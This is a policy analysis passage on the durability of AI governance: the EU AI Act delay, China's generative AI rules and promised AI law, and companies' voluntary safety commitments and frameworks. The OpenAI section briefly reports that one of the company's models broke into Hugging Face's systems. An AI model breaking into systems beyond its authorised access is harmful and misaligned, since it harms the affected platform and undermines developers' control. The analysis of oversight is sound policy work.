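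There is good evidence that the Commission listened to industry. Soares cites an analysis by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. At one consultation, organisers used an electronic poll to ask which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry". This does not prove that industry influenced the decision to delay, and the missing standards and authorities were real problems. Companies also did not get everything they wanted. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that by July 2026 industry was complaining that the EU's wider deregulation drive was too slow, while digital-rights groups said it went too far.

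Foreign pressure is harder to demonstrate. In his Paris speech of February 2025, Vice President Vance also objected to other governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. However, the duties on general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on those companies, kept their dates. The delay helped a much wider group of businesses, including European manufacturers, banks and employers. This pattern fits pressure from European industry better than pressure from Washington.

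The timing is more worrying for anyone who relies on European law. Biden's order ended after an election, but in Europe outsiders had no change of government to suggest that the dates might move. As Caroli noted, the leaders who now wanted to change the act were the same ones who had celebrated it a year earlier. European voters had elected a new Parliament in June 2024, but Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the act and when it proposed the delay.

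Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, criticises the delay from the opposite position, that the act overregulates high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), she argues that the EU mostly gave itself more time when it should have fixed the law's design. The standards have to work in fields as different as healthcare and policing, so a standard that suits one may be nearly useless in another. Few organisations are qualified to carry out the required assessments. Companies may also have to satisfy several overlapping laws, and a start-up that is unsure which assessment it needs could be just as unsure in December 2027.

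Raposo praises the ban on non-consensual intimate images for closing a real gap, and sees it as proof that the EU can still legislate on substance. The new EU-wide sandbox also responds to a real problem, since small developers would have struggled with many different national ones. But Raposo doubts that companies will volunteer for close supervision when they get little in return beyond guidance and some protection from fines.

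If Raposo is right, the delay makes a second one more likely, because the reasons for the first will still exist when the new date approaches. The record on standards supports this. Marcelin reports that the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended it to August 2025, and that the standards bodies missed both deadlines. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, when the rest were still unfinished.

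### What observers outside the EU concluded

A few foreign commentators have drawn conclusions from the delay. In Caixin's *欧盟人工智能法案的仓促转身* ("The EU AI Act's hasty about-turn", 2026), the Chinese commentator Jin Yao writes that lawmakers began revising the law before most of it had taken effect. Jin argues that the EU legislated early to try to gain a leading voice in global AI governance, and that its regulatory ambition inevitably conflicted with industrial reality because the technology and business models had not matured.

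Jin does not accuse European leaders of insincerity, but a reader in Beijing who accepted this explanation would expect any AI law written ahead of the technology to be delayed or weakened, however many institutions have to agree to the change. The Ukrainian outlet Ekonomichna Pravda was blunter, with a headline that began "Something went wrong". These are press views, and officials in either country may think differently.

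For a government worried about catastrophic risk, the most relevant evidence is which duties EU lawmakers kept on schedule. They postponed the high-risk duties but not the model duties. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that these lawmakers are seriously concerned about catastrophic risk. Suppose also that concerned lawmakers would make this choice with a probability of 60%, and unconcerned lawmakers with a probability of 40%, because they would often postpone both sets of duties. Seeing the choice should then raise the observer's estimate from 60% to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. A delay can therefore strengthen the evidence that a government takes catastrophic risk seriously, if the duties that address that risk stay on schedule.

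The argument weakens if the model duties were politically easy to keep. The companies that bear them are mostly American, with Mistral among the few exceptions, so European politicians lost little support at home by keeping the duties. If unconcerned lawmakers were just as likely as concerned ones to keep them, the estimate would stay at 60%. But keeping them risked a quarrel with Washington, which unconcerned lawmakers would have had more reason to avoid. The first figure is probably too high, but some increase from 60% seems justified.

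Foreign governments will be able to tell before December 2027 whether the high-risk dates are firmer this time. If another postponement took as long as the last one, the Commission would have to propose it by about the end of March 2027 for it to take effect before the high-risk rules apply to stand-alone systems that December. A proposal that changed only the dates could come several months later and still take effect in time.

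## Administrative measures in China and voluntary commitments by companies

The EU needed eight months of public argument among three institutions to postpone part of its AI Act. Private companies and Chinese ministries can change their AI rules without a legislature's approval. Even so, China's main rule on generative AI has been in force for more than three years, far longer than Biden's executive order lasted. Several leading AI companies, however, have dropped or weakened their most demanding safety promise.

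### The rank of China's AI rules

In China, laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee rank just below the constitution. The State Council's regulations come next, followed by the departmental rules of ministries and similar agencies. Agencies also issue notices and guidelines, known as normative documents, which rank lowest. China has no dedicated AI law in force, according to the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in China*, so most of its AI rules come from the lower ranks.

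| Instrument | Issuing body | Legal rank | Start | Amendments since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI services | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies | Departmental rule | August 2023 | None known |
| Measures on labelling AI-generated content | CAC and three other agencies | Normative document | September 2025 | None known |
| Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Law | January 2026 | None known |
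| Guidelines on AI agents | CAC and two other agencies | Normative document | Issued May 2026 | None known |
| Comprehensive AI law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Law | No official draft yet | – |

The Interim Measures issued by the CAC, China's internet regulator, cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that companies only develop or use internally. Companies must keep banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state, out of these services, and services that could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment. Although the measures are called interim, they have no expiry date.

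The agencies seem to have changed this rule more before it took effect than afterwards. Their April 2023 draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate. The final version, issued three months later, only requires companies to take effective steps to improve the data.

Many companies must also file details of their algorithms with the CAC under an earlier rule on recommendation systems. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies that break that rule can face fines, suspension of business and, in the worst case, criminal liability. By October 2025, China had approved thousands of filings, so outsiders could see that officials were still applying the rule.

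The labelling measures require companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video visibly and in the file's metadata. The four agencies issued the measures by notice rather than as a formal departmental rule, so they can follow looser procedures to replace them. The CAC, the industry ministry and the economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), issued the guidelines on AI agents that DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes.

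The Standing Committee added the AI article to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 (Xinhua, *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development*, 2025). The article directs the state to support AI research and strengthen ethical governance, risk prevention and safety supervision. *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, published by the directory Legal 500, points out that the article creates no detailed duties for companies. The highest-ranking Chinese rule on AI therefore requires the least of developers. In practice, it gives ministries a firmer legal basis for new rules.

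### A promised AI law

The State Council planned in both 2023 and 2024 to send the legislature a draft AI law, then left the draft out of its plan for 2025. In 2026, officials repeatedly promised to move faster:

- In May the State Council put faster work on comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda for the year, according to the regulatory news service MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).
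- Later that month a vice justice minister said that the ministry would speed up legislation on AI (MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026)).
- On 31 July an NDRC spokesperson promised to accelerate the AI law, as the Chinese technology site IT Home reported.
- In early November officials again announced AI legislation, along with safety standards covering AI systems from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable in the reports.

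Zhao Leji, the chairman of China's legislature, said only that it would step up research on AI legislation in 2026 (MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions*).

Foreign governments should probably infer less from each new announcement, because officials could have made all of them even if no draft was close. The lack of a law is harder to interpret. China's leadership, unlike an American president, faces no opponents who can block a statute, so three years without a law suggest that it has not decided what it wants or does not consider a law urgent. But the leadership can also regulate AI through ministries, so it has less reason to hurry even if it is concerned.

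### Can a stable leadership replace veto players?

The Interim Measures look about as easy to change as a US executive order if we consider only veto players. Seven agencies would normally have to agree on a new joint version, but all seven answer to the same Party leadership, and one of them, the CAC, is a second name for a Party office.

The measures' main protection is that the party in power does not change. In the earlier worked example, an American order had a 55% chance of surviving the next change of term. If the Chinese leadership had a 5% chance each year of abandoning a given AI measure, the measure's chance of lasting four years would be 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The yearly risk would have to be about 14% for the measure to be as fragile as the American order.

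The 5% is a guess, and the Party's record in other fields includes both long-lasting policies and abrupt reversals. It kept the one-child policy for about 35 years but dropped most of its zero-COVID restrictions in December 2022, less than two months after Xi Jinping had defended them at a Party congress. Protests broke out shortly before the change, but foreign governments had no electoral calendar to help them predict when it would come.

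A Chinese measure is therefore probably more durable than a US order on a contested subject, but it is harder to predict when it will end. A government that needs reassurance only until the next American inauguration can rely on an order from a president who is committed to it. A new Party leader in China might also reconsider the policy, but outsiders don't know when Xi will leave office.

Chinese officials can also stop applying a rule without repealing it. Because China's press is censored, foreign observers might take longer to notice this than they did with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department abandoned in a press release. Continued publication of algorithm filings reduces this problem somewhat.

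Writing the ministries' duties into law would probably protect those duties less in China than in the United States, since the same leadership would still decide whether to keep them. But the ministries would have to settle their differences before a law passed, and legislators normally publish drafts for comment. Other governments would learn from the law's passage that the leadership had reached a considered position.

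Even a very durable Chinese measure may be weak evidence of whether the leadership fears an AI catastrophe. The Party controls what people publish whether or not they use AI, so it would probably have issued most of the Interim Measures and the labelling rules even if it had never worried about losing control of AI. Biden's short-lived reporting duty was better evidence of such worry because it covered self-replicating models.

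The standards announced in November 2026 are not yet in force, but they would cover AI development, which the Interim Measures largely leave out. AiSeek reports that they respond partly to the possibility that AI could escape human control. If they force Chinese developers to delay models, other governments will have good evidence that Beijing accepts some economic loss to reduce that danger.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

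In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks with governments and each other, and protect model weights from theft. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues.

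The White House created no system for checking whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, also note that the commitments remained in place after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. They required nothing of the government, so a new president had little reason to cancel them.

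The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to explain what it would do if a model reached one. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not bring the risk below the threshold.

Twenty companies eventually signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI from China. Eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese companies, had not published a safety framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The breach is unusually clear because anyone can check whether a framework exists. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging two of the signatories, Z.ai and the French company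 Mistral, to publish one in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### Scoring the promises

Researchers have scored both sets of promises, but they measured different things. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had kept the White House commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed how much the twelve frameworks published after Seoul commit companies to do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, graded companies' safety practices more broadly.

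| Study | Evidence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public disclosures by 16 companies up to the end of 2024 | 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments | Average 53%; OpenAI highest at 83%, Apple lowest at 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 published frameworks | 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power | Median 18%; Anthropic highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8% |
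| Future of Life Institute | Practices of nine companies up to 3 June 2026 | 37 indicators, graded by seven experts | Anthropic highest at C+; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed |

Two researchers in the White House study independently judged whether each company satisfied each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 judgments, and the team discussed the rest. A company received a point only if it had published enough evidence itself. The 53% may be too low because the companies had promised to publish only some of this information. It may also be too high because companies that make no audio or image models received full marks for labelling such content.

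Companies did best on promises that also served their commercial interests. All 16 reported what their models could do, which helps them sell the models. On protecting model weights, the average score was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The study also gives this average as 22.9%, but 17% fits its scores for individual companies.) Some companies may have had good reason to keep their security measures secret, but secrecy can't explain the average of 34% for rewarding outsiders who find flaws, because such rewards work only if people know about them.

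Only OpenAI and Anthropic received a point for sharing information with the government, based on their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. This is probably one of the more useful findings for a foreign observer, because shared test results let officials act on a danger the company might prefer to ignore.

The study also doesn't show how much the promises changed companies' behavior. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. The early group may have tried harder to keep its word, but Wang and colleagues think its existing business practices probably fitted the commitments better. Companies that were going to test their models anyway could promise to do so without changing their plans, and research on treaties has the same selection problem.

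The Seoul frameworks scored low largely because they leave companies a lot of discretion. Many use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the gap was not due to immature science.

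These figures cover only companies' written promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their safety frameworks. Anthropic and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, have committed to outside reviews. Anthropic's review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether it reduced risk enough.

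### How companies rewrote their safety frameworks

Companies can revise their own frameworks, and several have added clauses that let them relax safeguards that competitors don't match. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found such reasoning, stated or implied, in at least six of the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025.

| Date | Company | Position on competitors |
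|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or would soon reach, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
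| April 2025 | OpenAI | Might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Removed the February wording, but could still adjust security if similar public models had weaker protection |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to pause and made its strictest safeguards depend on its lead or on its rivals' safeguards |

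OpenAI attached conditions to its clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It promises to confirm that the risks have really changed, announce any adjustment, check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and remain more protective than the rival. A secret adjustment would break the promise, though OpenAI itself would judge compliance with most of the conditions.

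Anthropic's change went further. Its original policy committed it to pause training and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

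Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards and let the company weaken them if rivals fell short. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. For its most capable models, it will match its competitors' safeguards if it has strong evidence that every one of them can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If there were five such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting that standard, the chance that all five would meet it would be only about 33%.

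The companies' argument has some force, because restricting a model may do little to prevent misuse if a similarly dangerous one is already widely available without safeguards. But Williams and colleagues point out that a company can rarely measure a rival's capabilities or safeguards accurately. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to them.

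Small concessions can also accumulate. If six companies revised their safeguards in turn, and each accepted 5% more risk than the one before, the last would accept 34% more than the original level. Standards could fall suddenly if the same careless competitor triggered several companies' clauses.

Not all revisions weaken the frameworks. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. The board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish a record of what changed. These checks are internal, and no outside body has to approve a change.

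Williams and Freund first reacted badly to Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its voluntary commitments, then came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

### Does reputation hold companies to their word?

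Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply that breaking them has consequences. When a company repeatedly makes the same promise in public and in measurable terms, employees, customers and regulators can hold it to that promise. Breaking it then harms the company's reputation, which makes the company somewhat less free to back out. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

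OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is probably the best recent evidence for this view. Its framework required safeguards during development for any model with "Critical" capabilities, and early tests suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might reach that level in hacking. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reports that it:

- paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks;
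- kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold;
- added monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

OpenAI said that its new security standards had brought great cost and delays to research. But one of its models had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the company had urgent reasons to act even without a promise. It also began to rewrite its framework as its models neared the most serious thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A stricter version will support the argument that reputation holds companies to their commitments, while higher thresholds will mean that OpenAI kept its old promise only until doing so became expensive.

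Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy harmed its reputation with some people. In a reply to the online post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled more than a dozen times when employees had described the old policy as binding. The company went ahead with the change anyway, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who argued that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

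The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally and had gradually abandoned earlier bans on military uses of their models. Anthropic still received the highest grade in the institute's index, and its overall grade did not fall. Its reputation depends partly on how it compares with its rivals, so it loses less by weakening a promise when they weaken theirs too.

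The compliance record suggests that concern for reputation is enough to make companies publish documents, run tests and explain their changes, at least when they already care about being known for safety. But eight of the Seoul signatories did not publish a framework, even though anyone could easily check whether they had. There is also little evidence that concern for reputation would make a company accept a long pause while its rivals continued. OpenAI's pause lasted only two weeks, while the Seoul commitments could in principle require a company to abandon a model altogether.

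### What company promises tell other governments

Even if a company keeps every promise, this is mainly evidence of the company's own values. In the earlier worked example, a set of voluntary commitments raised the probability that a government was concerned about AI risk only from 40% to 44%, because almost any government would be happy to announce promises that others have to keep.

Voluntary commitments by companies are stronger evidence that a government is concerned about AI safety if the government gives something up to secure them. Suppose it gave companies with good safety records preference in public contracts, even when their bids were more expensive. If a concerned government would do this 40% of the time and an unconcerned one 10%, seeing it would raise the estimated probability that the government is concerned from 40% to 73%. The Biden White House gave up nothing comparable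 for the promises companies made in July 2023, so the executive order it issued three months later was better evidence of its views. The same doubt applies to the voluntary US testing framework of 2026, unless the government shows that it will give something up to get companies to take part.

Legislators can also turn a company's promises into legal duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law shows that state legislators were willing to burden an important local industry, but it is weaker evidence of the federal government's willingness to do so.

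A law of this kind may also encourage companies to promise less. OpenAI now has a separate document for its obligations under California and EU law, while its older framework includes practices that go beyond them (OpenAI (2026)). Anthropic has made a similar separation. This may be sensible record-keeping, but it could also mean that companies can't be fined for breaking their most ambitious promises. A foreign government should check which document a promise is in before relying on it.

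A new president can revoke an executive order but not a company's promise. The main threat to these promises is competition, including from Chinese companies. Anthropic's policy, for example, ties some of its strictest safeguards to what its competitors do. China could therefore make American promises more durable by restraining its own developers and letting outsiders verify that it has done so.

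In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support for a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that this support is conditional on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on the same verifiable terms. None of the companies has agreed to pause first, or specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.
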